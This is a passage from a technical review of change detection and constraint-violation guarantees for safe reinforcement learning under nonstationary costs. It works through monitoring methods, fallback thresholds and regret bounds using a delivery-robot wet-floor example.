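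Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, keep a few true outcomes. In most of their experiments, each step has one observation with a true label and 15 with labels from a predictive model. In its simplest form, the risk estimate is

average loss with predicted labels + average (true loss − predicted loss)

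where the first average is over the 15 and the second uses the true label. The second term corrects the predictor's bias, so the estimate is right on average however bad the predictor is. The limit on false alarms needs no assumption about the predictor either. This version could detect a changed cost function, because the true outcomes would reveal it.

The method shortens the detection delay modestly. In an image task, the risk passed the limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about 800 for true labels alone, and a method without labels never raised one. In a question-answering task, the risk passed the limit at step 280, and the method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about 530 for true labels alone. Zhang and colleagues mostly allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is high if each alarm rewrites a safety constraint.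 Allowing a smaller chance would lengthen the delays.

### A threshold set by missed cases

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) starts from misses, whereas the tests above start from a limit on false alarms. The study simulates a local power network as a CMDP, with costs for out-of-range voltages, overloaded equipment and failed power-flow calculations. A learned controller runs the network, and several value models predict the distribution of its future returns. The more these predictions disagree, the less trustworthy the controller's action is. When the disagreement passes a threshold, a conservative optimiser takes over.

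To set the threshold, Zhang collects "critical" states, where the learned controller does much worse than a reference policy in cost or reward, and records the disagreement score in each. The designer picks a tolerable share of misses, ε, and sets the threshold so that a share ε of the critical states scores below it. On separate test episodes, this gave:

| Tolerated misses (ε) | Episodes that used the fallback | Excess constraint cost removed |
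|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

Going from 20% to 10% increases fallback use by 14.3 points and removes another 6.0 points of excess cost, so the stricter setting is worthwhile only if removing one point of excess cost justifies at least 2.4 points of extra fallback use. The fallback has little downside in this network, since at 10% it also removed 90.7% of the shortfall in reward. The downside would be much larger for a robot whose fallback is to stand still. ε also can't be used to predict misses in deployment if the critical states there differ from those used to set the threshold.

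The study also shows that detecting unfamiliar episodes is different from detecting harmful ones. Standard measures of how unusual a state is detected unfamiliar episodes almost as well as the disagreement score did. But their rank correlation with the excess constraint cost was at most 0.11, compared with 0.46 for the disagreement score.

None of this tests for a change in the cost function c, which stays fixed while loads, solar output and sensor readings change. If c changed for familiar states and actions, the value models' estimates would still agree until someone retrained the models.

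### Fall back first, revise later

The optimiser takes over at once, and nobody has to revise the constraint. Separating these two steps is useful because they have different losses. In the example with 1 unit a day for needless caution and 50 for a missed rise, the threshold is 2% for one day on a fallback policy and 50% for a ban that would last 500 days. The operator can therefore send the robot by dry routes as soon as q passes 2%, have someone inspect the floor that day, and write a ban only if q then exceeds 50%. One of the later hardware examples, a quadcopter system, similarly resets to a backup controller.

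Without the inspection or a fixed end date, the temporary response becomes a ban with a 2% threshold. The fallback also has to be safe after the change. If the dry route includes a ramp that the cleaners have also polished, switching to that route may lead to more falls.

The relaxing test matters as much as the detector when false alarms recur. Suppose the wet-floor hazard stays at 4% and the detector raises one false alarm per 10,000 wet crossings on average. Each alarm leads to a ban, during which the robot makes only one in 20 of its usual wet crossings, as probes. Collecting the 2,700 crossings needed to prove the hazard is below 5% would then take as long as 54,000 crossings normally take. The floor would be under a needless ban about 84% of the time, even though the detector's false alarm rate looks low.

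The same detector would be tolerable if the fallback were short. If missing a real change is 50 times as harmful as a day of unnecessary caution, an operator breaks even with 50 one-day false alarms for every real one. That rate is hard to accept for someone who has already inspected the floor 20 times and found nothing. If operators start ignoring alarms, the actual miss rate will be higher than the designer calculated.

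### The objection that loss ratios are guesses

The ratio of 50 between the harm of a missed rise and that of a needless detour is a guess. A ratio of 20 gives a threshold of 4.8%, and a ratio of 200 gives 0.5%. The guess matters most when harm is rare and the change is small. A tenfold difference in the ratio amounts to ln 10 = 2.3 units of evidence. If the chance of a fall rises from 1% to 2% per crossing, the robot needs about 590 crossings to collect that much evidence, and falls about 12 times while doing so. If the chance rises from 1% to 10%, it needs only about 16 crossings.

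Operators cannot avoid guessing how much worse a missed rise is than needless caution, because every alarm threshold implies a ratio between the two for a given prior. With q at 3%, the rule of waiting for seven falls in 300 crossings makes sense only if a missed rise is between 5 and 10 times as bad as needless caution. An operator who thinks it is 50 times as bad should not use that rule, even if its error rate is conventional.

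A more serious difficulty is that the person who picks the ratio may not bear the losses, as when the operator saves on detours and visitors in the corridor get hurt. For harm that no saving could justify, the ratio has no upper limit and the threshold goes to zero, so the formula would never relax the constraint. An operator who relaxes it anyway is using a finite ratio, which treats the harm as something a large enough saving could justify.

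## What can be guaranteed about violations when costs change

An operator can use a ratio of losses to make one decision about one floor. Over thousands of trips, the operator may also want a limit on the total excess harm, including falls that happen before the robot has adapted to a change. Researchers have proved such limits for algorithms that restart learning when a change detector raises an alarm, and for algorithms that steadily discard or discount old data without testing for changes.

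### Regret, violation and variation

Dynamic regret is DARLING's measure of lost reward, except that the best policy for each episode must now respect the constraint:

dynamic regret = Σ (best permitted reward in episode m − agent's reward in episode m)

Both rewards are expected totals, and the sum runs over M episodes. For an agent without constraints, minimising dynamic regret is the same as maximising total reward, as *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. A constrained agent can also lower its regret by breaking the constraint, so the theorems need a second measure, the cumulative constraint violation. It comes in two versions:

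net violation = max(0, Σ (cost in episode m − limit))

positive violation = Σ max(0, cost in episode m − limit)

Suppose the limit is 3%, and the robot falls on 3.7% of 1,000 crossings and then on 1% of the next 1,000. That is 7 falls over the limit in the first period and 20 under it in the second. The net violation is zero because the second period offsets the first, but the positive violation is 7 because it counts only the excess. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* for the positive version, because avoiding one collision doesn't repair an earlier crash. Both versions use expected costs. A single fall has a cost of 1 against a limit of 0.03, so a positive violation that counted actual falls would keep growing even under the best policy.

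A bound on the total violation is useful if it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, M, because the average violation per episode then shrinks towards zero. The decrease can be slow. If the total violation grows as M^(3/4), halving the average takes 16 times as many episodes.

Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that when constraints change arbitrarily, no algorithm can guarantee slow growth of both violation and regret against a benchmark policy that meets the constraints on average. The bounds below therefore include a measure of how much the environment changes, such as the variation budget described earlier. B denotes the total budget for changes in rewards, costs and dynamics.

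### Restarting on a schedule

Ding and Lavaei divide the run into epochs of equal length and discard the agent's value estimates at the start of each one. Within an epoch, the agent maximises

reward + price × (safety utility − floor)

The price rises while the utility is below the floor and drops while it is above.

A good epoch length roughly balances two losses. A learner typically loses about √L in an epoch of L episodes, so over M episodes it loses about M/√L. A change can also make its estimates inaccurate for up to L episodes, which adds about B × L. The two losses are equal when L = (M/B)^(2/3), and each is then M^(2/3) B^(1/3). Ding and Lavaei's best bounds on regret and net violation have this form.

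Besides this budget, the agent must know in advance how much the best policy changes. It must also know either a safety margin γ, such that in every episode some policy exceeds the floor by at least γ, or a separate budget for every epoch. With the safety margin, the bounds are proportional to 1/γ. If the dry route normally leaves the robot 2 points below its 3% limit, and a new polish cuts this margin to 0.1 points, the bounds become 20 times larger. Setting a separate budget for every epoch requires the designer to know roughly when the changes will come.

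*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) also uses scheduled restarts, but its agent learns the value of actions directly, without a model of the dynamics. If the designer doesn't know the budget, a second learning algorithm tries different guesses and keeps the ones that work well. This raises the regret bound from order M^(4/5) to M^(8/9), which over a million episodes more than triples the bound on the average loss per episode.

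Wei and colleagues prove only that net constraint violation is zero. Their agent aims slightly above the safety floor, so that later caution offsets early violations. The theorem also requires a very long run, about 10⁵⁶ episodes for an environment with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode and a margin of one unit of utility per episode. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the algorithm may do well much sooner, though without a guarantee.

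Scheduled restarts do help with an outdated ban. Each restart erases the evidence against wet floors, and the learners will test them again because they are optimistic about anything they haven't tried. If the floors are still slick, the robot will fall during those tests.

### Wider confidence bounds

The 2024 algorithm by Stradi and colleagues keeps all its data and instead widens its confidence bounds. It measures change by a corruption C. For costs, this is the total distance between each episode's average costs and the single fixed cost function that fits the whole run best. Rewards have their own total, and C is the larger of the two. After n visits to a state-action pair, the estimated cost has a margin of

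√(log term / 2n) + C/n + C/M

The first part of the margin covers chance, and the other two cover change. The agent then plans with the lowest plausible cost, which is the estimate minus the margin, so a wider margin makes it more permissive. This optimism ensures the agent never rules out the best permitted policy by mistake, and the violation stays limited because the margins shrink as data accumulate.

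Stradi and colleagues prove that regret and positive violation both grow as √M + C, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the problem's size. The result directly covers changing costs, but the dynamics must stay fixed. The regret is static, so it compares the learner with a single policy for the whole run. That policy has to meet the constraint only on average and may violate it in some episodes.

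For rare harm, the margins can be too wide to be useful. Suppose the robot makes one wet crossing on each of 10,000 trips, and the hazard rises from 4% to 6.4% halfway through. B is only 0.024, but C is 5,000 × 0.024 = 120. With 20 state-action pairs and a 5% chance of error, the margin at the end is 5.2 percentage points, of which 2.8 are for chance and 2.4 for change. The observed hazard is also 5.2%, so the lowest plausible hazard is about zero, and the agent would plan as if wet floors were harmless. C is small when the environment briefly departs from its normal state and returns, but after one lasting change it grows in proportion to the length of the run.

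When C is unknown, an outer algorithm runs several copies of the inner one, each with a different guess for C (2, 4, 8 and so on), and learns which copy to follow. Both bounds keep the same order, but the designer must know a lower bound on the safety margin.

*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana et al., 2026) improves on this for bandits. Its C includes only changes in the constraints, so a change in what the operator pays for speed no longer weakens the limit on violations. The agent doesn't need to know C. If it sees costs only for the actions it takes, it first explores uniformly at random for about √M rounds, then optimises over the actions that look permissible. This exploration raises the same safety problem as DARLING's probes.

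The table leaves out logarithmic factors and factors for the size of the problem. All these results assume that some policy satisfies the constraints, and most assume that it does so by a margin.

| Result | Violation | Regret | Needed in advance | Can later caution offset violations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei, with a margin | M^(2/3) B^(1/3) | M^(2/3) B^(1/3) | Budget and margin | Yes |
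| Ding and Lavaei, with local budgets | M^(3/4) to M^(5/6), times B^(1/3) | M^(3/4) to M^(2/3), times B^(1/3) | Total budget and one for each epoch | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues, known budget | Zero for very large M | M^(4/5) B^(1/3) | Budget | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues, unknown budget | Zero for very large M | M^(8/9) B^(1/3) | No budget | Yes |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2024 | √M + C | √M + C (static) | C, or a lower bound on the margin | No |
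| Stradi and colleagues, 2026, bandits | √M + C | √M + C√M (static) | No value for C | No |

*Bandits in Flux* (2026) combines dynamic regret with adversarial constraints in bandits. It points out that unconstrained problems are a special case of constrained ones, so every known lower bound on dynamic regret still applies.

### When the agent sees the constraint exactly

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a change detector in *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization*. In online convex optimisation, the agent picks a point from a convex set each round and then sees the whole loss and constraint functions. For example, a power scheduler chooses how much each client gets and then learns the network's capacity for that hour.

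The detector computes the largest difference between the new constraint function and the previous one over all possible decisions. It raises an alarm when this difference exceeds three times its recent average plus a tiny constant. The algorithm then resets its penalty on violations to zero and learns a new one. While the constraint stays the same, the difference is exactly zero, so false alarms are impossible. After the constraint jumps, the alarm comes one round later.

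For N abrupt changes in M rounds, Liu and colleagues give a bound of order √(NM) on positive violation. If the constraint instead drifts by at most δ per round, the bound is √(Mδ) + Mδ, which grows in proportion to M unless the drift becomes slower in longer runs. Detection delay adds a separate term:

extra violation per change ≤ delay in rounds × largest violation in one round

With a delay of one round, this term is negligible.

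The proofs have gaps. The regret proof for drift contains a term of order M^(3/4) that the theorem omits. Liu and colleagues state that no algorithm can have a violation below order √(NM), but in the example meant to prove this, x = 0 satisfies every constraint in every round, so an algorithm that always chose zero would have no violation.

The experiments support the detector more directly. In a simulation with 20 temporary cuts in capacity over 10,000 rounds, the full algorithm had a total violation of 123, compared with 340 for a standard method with a fixed step size, but its loss was 8% higher. Removing the resets raised its violation by 38% in this simulation but made almost no difference under smooth drift.

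Noisy costs would change this result considerably. A robot observes only whether it fell on the floor it crossed, so it can't compute the difference between two hazard functions. If the designer instead used the absolute difference between successive outcomes, a constant 4% hazard would produce a 1 on about 8% of crossings and a 0 on the rest, and nearly every 1 would trigger a false alarm. Each false alarm would reset the penalty weight to zero, and the agent would ignore the constraint until the weight had risen again.

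Liu and colleagues suggest, without a full proof, that noise with standard deviation σ adds a violation of order σ√M. But their agent still sees the whole noisy constraint function. A designer who has only a record of falls needs a sequential test, and the delay term is then no longer negligible. The CUSUM from earlier, with one false alarm per 10,000 wet crossings, takes about 490 wet crossings to detect a rise in the fall rate from 4% to 6.4%, which adds about 12 falls per change.

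### A floor on reward

Mukherjee (2022), in *Safety Aware Changepoint Detection for Piecewise i.i.d. Bandits*, combines a detector for noisy data with a safety condition. The agent has a default action, and at every round t it must satisfy

its total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × the default action's total reward over the same rounds

Here α is the share of reward the agent may risk, not a false alarm rate. The agent keeps a safety budget, computed from cautious estimates of what it has earned and a generous estimate of what the default action would have earned. It may explore while the budget is positive and takes the default action when the budget runs out. The detector compares an action's average reward before and after every possible change time, and raises an alarm when the confidence intervals for the two averages don't overlap. One version of the algorithm then resets every action, and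 the other resets only the affected action.

For G changes, the second version's regret bound is of order G√(KM log M) + G log M / (αμ), where K is the number of actions and μ is the lowest average reward of the default. The last term is the regret added by the safety constraint. The theorem assumes that the time between changes is at least twice the detection delay. Until an alarm, the budget relies on estimates from before the change, so it may permit exploration that is no longer justified.

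This safety condition limits losses in reward, not a separate cost, so a floor on delivery income, for example, doesn't limit falls. The designer could define the reward as 1 for a safe crossing and 0 for a fall, but would then need a much smaller α than the 0.7 in Mukherjee's main experiments. If the default route has a 1% chance of a fall, α = 0.7 lets the robot fall on 70% of its crossings. Limiting falls to 3% requires an α of about 0.02, which makes the reward lost to the safety condition about 35 times larger. The condition also applies to a running total, so past successes can offset later harm.

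### Testing a forecast

If change is gradual, the agent can forecast it. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, replace a known safe policy only when a candidate passes a test of its future performance. Their algorithm, SPIN, repeats these steps:

1. Split the past episodes into a training set and a test set.
2. Estimate how each policy would have performed in each past episode, by reweighting the recorded rewards according to how probable that policy's actions were.
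3. Fit a smooth trend to these estimates and extend it to a future episode.
4. Use the training set to find the candidate with the highest lower confidence bound on its forecast.
5. On the test set, adopt the candidate only if its lower bound exceeds the safe policy's upper bound. Otherwise, keep the safe policy.

The confidence intervals come from a wild bootstrap, which refits the trend many times after randomly altering the residuals. They are meant to keep the chance that an update worsens future performance at or below α. This limit applies to each update, so at α = 5%, a hundred updates could produce five bad policies on average.

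SPIN assumes that performance follows a smooth trend and that the agent's actions don't cause the change. A limit on how fast the dynamics and rewards change would not be enough, because with a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, a change of 0.001 in the transition probabilities could shift a policy's return by almost 10 per episode, out of a maximum of 100. Chandak and colleagues exclude jumps, such as damage to a robot. They also acknowledge that the reweighting has high variance. For instance, if the candidate gives every recorded action a probability of 0.9 and the old policy gave it 0.5, an episode's weight is multiplied by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, over ten steps.

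SPIN's guarantee concerns reward relative to the old policy. If a new polish makes every route more dangerous, the "safe" policy can exceed the fall limit even when SPIN works as intended. To apply the method to costs, the designer could forecast total cost and require its upper bound to stay below the limit. The forecast would include changes in both hazards and routes without separating them.

### Letting old safety data fade

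*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) presents TVSafeOpt, which, unlike the optimistic algorithms, forbids an uncertain action until recent evidence shows that it is safe. It models the safety function with a Gaussian process, which predicts a value and an uncertainty for each action from measurements of similar actions. The kernel, which defines similarity, also depends on time. In one example, a safety measurement has a correlation of 0.61 with the value 15 steps later and 0.14 with the value 30 steps later. As the data age, the uncertainty grows and the set of permitted actions shrinks, even without an alarm.

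An action stays permitted if

lower bound at a permitted action − allowance for distance − allowance for time ≥ 0

where a positive value means safe. If the assumptions hold, every permitted action is safe at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the designer's chosen chance of error. This covers a changing safety function directly and is stricter than any bound on cumulative violation, since caution at one time can't pay for harm at another. However, the designer must know an initial set of safe actions and how fast the safety function can change across actions and over time. A larger jump would break the guarantee. If no action passes, the algorithm stops, so a real system would need a fallback policy.

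In a simulation of three gas compressors, the permitted sets contained 73.9% fewer unsafe actions than those of SafeOpt, an earlier method that ignores time. They also covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region, and regret was 74.9% higher. Because the limits on change are hard to estimate, Li and colleagues offer a practical version that doesn't use them, but the safety theorem doesn't cover that version.

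The measurements in these experiments were continuous, with a noise standard deviation of 0.01. The robot would need about 380 crossings to estimate a 4% hazard that precisely by counting falls, and by then the data from the first crossings might already be out of date.

### When detection beats steady forgetting

Whether scheduled restarts or change detection has the smaller bound depends on how the change is spread across episodes. With M = 1,000,000 episodes and a variation budget of B = 10, the bound for scheduled restarts is M^(2/3) B^(1/3), or about 21,500 without constants, however the change is spread out. The bound for detection is about √(NM), where N is the number of changes. This is 2,000 if the budget consists of four large jumps. If the environment changes slightly in every episode, the bound is a million, which guarantees nothing because it equals the number of episodes.

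The detection figure is still an extrapolation for noisy safety costs. DARLING's bound of this order covers regret from changing rewards and dynamics, Liu and colleagues assume exact constraints, and Mukherjee's safety condition is a minimum on reward. Mukherjee's experiments are consistent with the extrapolation, since the algorithms that detect changes had lower regret than one that discounts old rewards in a test with three jumps in 8,000 rounds.

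The result is similar for the robot's falls. Suppose the cleaners switch to the slick polish five times in 100,000 wet crossings and announce each return to the old one. Until the robot adapts to a switch, it falls 2.4 extra times per 100 wet crossings, and each restart causes another 5 falls while it relearns. The best fixed schedule restarts about every 2,900 crossings and leads to about 350 extra falls. The CUSUM leads to about 130, including those caused by ten false alarms.

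Larger jumps favour detection even more. The extra harm per crossing grows in proportion to the jump, but when the jump is small compared with the hazard, the detection delay is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the jump.

Constant small changes reverse the advantage. If the wet-floor hazard starts at 4% and shifts by 0.24 points every 2,000 crossings, the standard formula gives a delay of about 125,000 crossings for detecting one shift, during which the hazard would change some 60 times. Discarding old data limits how outdated the estimate can become, but the estimate is still imprecise because 2,000 crossings leave a standard error of 0.44 points, nearly twice the size of one shift. The robot can therefore follow the hazard only after several shifts have added up, and the operator needs to leave a margin below the limit to cover changes not yet reflected in the estimate.

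## Simulated tests of change detectors

Most of the delays calculated so far assume that the detector knows the old hazard exactly. A working agent must learn what is normal from its own data, and simulations are the easiest way to find out how well detectors perform under that condition. The experimenter decides when the environment changes, and can therefore count the steps from the change to the alarm and any alarms raised before the change. The experiments below change rewards or dynamics, not safety costs, so their results apply to costs only with further assumptions.

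### Poor predictions as evidence of change

A model-based detector learns to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. One poor prediction may be due to chance, but several in a row suggest that the environment has changed since the model learned it.

It is hard to decide how many poor predictions should count as a change. An early method, RLCD, keeps a model for each context and adds a new one when all existing models have high error scores. In *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar (2019) ran RLCD on simulated environments that changed only once, and it created more than four models.

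Alegre and colleagues replaced the error score with a multivariate version of CUSUM. Their method, Model-Based RL Context Detection (MBCD), repeats these steps:

1. **Predict.** An ensemble of neural networks predicts the next state and the reward. Each network gives a mean and a variance for every number it predicts. MBCD merges them into one Gaussian distribution, whose variance also includes the disagreement between the networks' means.
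2. **Score the known contexts.** For each context k in its library, MBCD keeps a CUSUM, W_k, that compares context k's predictions with the current context's.
3. **Score an unknown context.** A further sum, W_new, grows when the current model predicts badly.
4. **Choose.** If no sum passes the threshold h, the context stays the same. Otherwise MBCD switches to the context with the largest sum and resets all the sums. If that is W_new, it adds a new ensemble to the library and starts the new policy as a copy of the old one.
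5. **Learn.** MBCD trains the ensemble on real data from the current context, and the policy on both real data and transitions that the ensemble simulates.

The rule for a new context needs some explanation, because nobody has a model of a context that has never occurred. MBCD imagines one whose prediction misses the actual outcome by δ standard deviations in every dimension. If z is the current model's error in one dimension, measured in the model's own standard deviations, the Gaussian formulas give

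score = ½ Σ (z² − δ²)

where the sum runs over the dimensions. With δ = 2, an error of three standard deviations adds 2.5, and a perfect prediction subtracts 2. If the model is right, z² averages 1, so each dimension subtracts 1.5 per step on average.

Lorden's limit on false alarms doesn't strictly apply to this score, which is not a true likelihood ratio because the imagined prediction changes with every outcome. This hardly matters at h = 100, the threshold Alegre and colleagues give as an example, which corresponds to a false alarm rate of about 10⁻⁴³ per step. At that threshold, false alarms will come from inaccurate models rather than chance. MBCD therefore has a warm-up period in each new context and starts the sums only when the networks largely agree.

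The main experiment used a simulated half-cheetah, a two-dimensional running robot. The changes were a faulty joint, a headwind and a new target speed. Alegre and colleagues report that the sums passed the threshold only a few steps after a change, but they show the delays only in graphs and do not count false alarms. In a harder test, the context changed every 25 steps after an initial training period. MBCD earned almost as much reward as an oracle that had the best policy for each context and detected every change immediately.

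GrBAL and ReBAL train a single model to adapt quickly and have no change detector. MBCD earned more reward than both when random joints failed every 100 steps. In a maze with moving walls and goals, it also coped better with contexts unlike any in training.

MBCD treated the headwind as the default context instead of creating a separate model for it, because the wind barely changed the robot's movements and one policy worked well in both contexts. Missing this change did no lasting harm to the reward, but the same wind could affect safety if the robot ran along the edge of a platform.

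MBCD detects a faulty joint quickly because the fault disturbs continuous measurements at every step. To pass a threshold of 100 in five steps, the score has to rise by an average of 20 per step. When the delivery robot's wet-floor hazard rises from 4% to 6.4%, a score based on the record of falls rises by only about 0.0064 per crossing. With the same threshold, detection would take about 15,700 wet crossings, during which the robot would fall about 380 more times than it would have at 4%. The finding that a very strict threshold causes little delay therefore doesn't apply to rare harm.

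### Adding a cost predictor

MBCD's score combines the next state and the reward, so the agent cannot tell from an alarm which of them changed. Because the score is a sum with one part for each predicted number, a designer could add a cost predictor and keep separate sums for states, rewards and costs, much as Gerogiannis and colleagues keep separate streams for rewards and transitions. If the cost is a fall, the cost predictor is a hazard model and its sum is the risk-adjusted CUSUM described earlier.

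Adding the cost to the joint score would work badly. Suppose the model predicts ten state measurements and the tilt of a coffee mug, with δ = 2, and only the tilt changes. The ten unchanged measurements subtract 15 per step on average, so the mean tilt would have to shift by more than 5.7 standard deviations before W_new started to rise. If the tilt had its own sum, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations would be enough.

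A cost predictor can also cause a false alarm when the policy enters unfamiliar states. Suppose the operator starts to reward speed, and the robot takes a ramp for the first time. A network trained only on flat floors predicts a tilt of 2 degrees with a standard deviation of 1, but the real tilt is 6. The error of four standard deviations adds 6 to the sum. After a few more steps on the ramp, the sum looks like strong evidence that the cost function has changed.

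The ensemble offers some protection. If the networks' means for the ramp have a standard deviation of 3, the combined variance is 1 + 9 = 10. The same error is then only 1.3 standard deviations and subtracts 1.2. But networks that learned from much the same data can all have the same error, and then disagreement doesn't widen the variance. MBCD's warm-up comes at the start of a context, so it doesn't help if the robot reaches the ramp much later. The designer could ignore scores wherever the networks disagree, but this would also hide a real change there, because by the time the networks agreed, they would have learned the new cost as normal.

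*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the cost function change with a hidden context much like Tomashevskiy's. In its driving example, denser traffic or more aggressive drivers change both how nearby cars move and how risky a manoeuvre is. In such models, detecting a new context does not prove that the cost function has changed, because two contexts can have the same costs but different dynamics.

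Other detectors monitor a single component. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) detects changes in transition probabilities from sequences of states, so it would miss a change in cost that did not affect the robot's movements. The detector from Liu and colleagues monitors only the constraint, but it needs noise-free data.

### Falling reward within an episode

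An operator may have no model of the environment and no access to the agent's internals. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, monitor only the rewards of a trained agent with a fixed policy. Rewards within an episode are far from independent. In the half-cheetah simulation, correlations last for hundreds of steps, and some parts of an episode are much noisier than others.

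Their test gives each time step its own weight. From a set of reference episodes, it estimates the covariance matrix V of the rewards at different steps. The statistic is

s = Σ wₜ xₜ, with w = V⁻¹1

where xₜ is the reward at step t and 1 is a vector of ones. The test raises an alarm when s is too low. If the steps are uncorrelated, each weight is one over the variance, so noisy steps count for little.

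If an episode has two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and both means drop by 1, the plain total drops by 2. Its standard deviation is about 10, so the change is 0.2 standard deviations. The weighted sum drops by one standard deviation. Getting the same evidence from the plain total would take about 25 times as many episodes.

Greenberg and Mannor prove that this test is optimal when rewards are normally distributed and drop by the same amount at every step. When rewards are not normally distributed, the test is still at least as powerful as a test of the average if the drop is uniform and the test covers many episodes. For uneven drops, they offer a variant that sums only the worst 90% of time steps. A mixed test runs this variant alongside two standard tests.

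To control false alarms, they simulate the whole monitoring procedure:

1. Draw complete episodes at random from the reference data and join them into a long record. This preserves the correlations within each episode.
2. Run every test at every point where the monitor would run it, and note the lowest p-value.
3. Repeat this many times, and set the threshold so that 5% of the simulated records give a false alarm.

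The monitor can therefore use several tests and time windows at once without exceeding the false-alarm limit. In the experiments, this limit was 5% per run of 30 or 50 episodes, which is roughly one false alarm per 600 or 1,000 episodes. The measured rates were close to 5% in all three environments: a pendulum, the half-cheetah and a walking humanoid.

Each changed condition had 100 runs. The new tests detected a higher control cost in every run in all three environments, usually within a few episodes. Three standard tests had very poor detection rates: ordinary CUSUM, a test of the average, and Hotelling's test, which checks several variables at once. In the pendulum task, the test of the average missed even a tripled control cost. The standard tests sometimes did worse with more data, because the later part of a half-cheetah episode is mostly noise.

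The weighting can also make detection worse. With a longer pendulum, most rewards fell but the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, so the weighted sum was misleading. The mixed test gave reasonable results in all the conditions.

The "control cost" here is a penalty for using force and is part of the reward, so these results do not cover a safety cost. An operator could run the same test on safety costs with the sign reversed. The test would detect that a fixed policy had become more harmful per episode but, like any test on total cost, could not identify the cause.

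The test would also lose much of its advantage when falls are rare. The variance of a rare yes-or-no outcome is roughly its hazard, so the test would give a fall on a dry floor about four times the weight of a fall on a wet one. Those weights are sensible if every hazard rises by the same number of percentage points, but if every hazard doubles, the best linear weights are almost equal and a simple count of falls does about as well. If the reference data contain no falls at some time step, the estimated variance for that step is zero and V has no inverse. The method for controlling false alarms is easier to reuse, because it works with any statistic as long as whole episodes are independent and the policy stays fixed.

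### Testing whether the Q-function has changed

The test in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* looks for changes that would alter the agent's best decisions. The optimal Q-function gives the expected total future reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum is over the next action a′, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

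The test works on records that already exist. For each candidate change time u, it estimates one Q-function from the data before u and another from the data after u. It then computes

√(share of time before u × share after u) × difference between the two Q-functions

and keeps the largest value over all u. The difference can be an average over the recorded states and actions, or the largest gap anywhere, with or without dividing by its standard error. A bootstrap estimates how large the statistic would get by chance. To find the latest change, the analyst applies the test to longer and longer stretches of recent data until it rejects stationarity.

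The researchers simulated 25 or 100 people over 100 time steps, with a change at step 50. There were four scenarios, each with 100 runs:

| | Reward function | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | Abrupt change | Constant |
| Scenario 2 | Smooth change | Constant |
| Scenario 3 | Constant | Abrupt change |
| Scenario 4 | Constant | Smooth change |

The test kept false rejections near the intended 5% in all four cases. It detected abrupt changes more easily than smooth ones, and its power increased with more people or more data from before the change. A rejection does not show whether rewards or transitions changed, even though the experiment varies them separately.

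In another simulation, the transitions changed at step 25 of 50, and the test examined only the data from after the change, when the environment was constant. It produced too many false rejections because people's states were still moving towards their new long-run distribution. Leaving out the first five steps after the change solved the problem. A change in the visitation distribution can therefore cause false alarms even in a test that isn't meant to respond to it.

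The researchers also applied the test to the 2018 Intern Health Study, which followed newly qualified US doctors for 26 weeks. Each week, each intern had a one in four chance of getting activity messages from an app. The reward was the intern's average daily step count. The researchers learned new messaging policies from the first 22 weeks and used the last four to estimate how well the policies would work.

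For 141 interns in emergency medicine, the test detected a change about six weeks before the end of the training data. A policy learned only from the later weeks led to an estimated 130 to 170 more steps a day than one learned from all the data. For 211 interns in pediatrics, discarding the older data reduced the policy's estimated daily steps by 40 to 110. The pattern of p-values suggested that conditions had changed twice and that the latest conditions resembled those before the first change, so the discarded weeks were still useful. For 125 interns in family practice, the test detected no change.

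The pediatrics result suggests that deleting an agent's safety record after an alarm can be risky. If the cleaners return to the old polish, the robot's old falls become relevant again. MBCD keeps a library of past contexts for such cases.

A designer could replace the reward in the Q-function test with the safety cost, but with the usual discount factor, a change in the dynamics would still trigger the test. Setting the discount factor γ to zero would prevent this, because Q(s, a) would then be the expected immediate cost, c(s, a). The published experiments used γ values of 0.9 and 0.95, so they don't show how well the test would perform with γ = 0. The test would also need enough falls before and after each candidate date to estimate a hazard function for each period.

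### Dating a change and detecting it

Padakandla and colleagues record the current state, the reward and the next state at each step, and check these records for a change in distribution. Their algorithm, Context Q-learning, keeps a separate table of action values for each context. It requires the order of the contexts in advance and moves to the next one whenever it detects a change. A false alarm can therefore put it one context ahead of the environment.

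In randomly generated decision processes with 2,000 samples and a change at sample 1,000, the average estimated change time was between 987 and 1,001, depending on how the agent explored, with a standard deviation of 26 to 35. A rival method, ECP, averaged between 1,006 and 1,028, with a standard deviation of up to 60. With three changes, at samples 500, 1,000 and 1,500, the average estimates were 520, 1,059 and 1,510, while ECP found only one change.

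These figures measure how accurately the method dates a change, not how soon it can raise an alarm. Padakandla and colleagues treat them as evidence of a short detection delay, but an average estimate of 987 is earlier than the change itself. An accurate date is still useful after an alarm, because the operator can use it to work out which falls belong to the old hazard and which to the new one.

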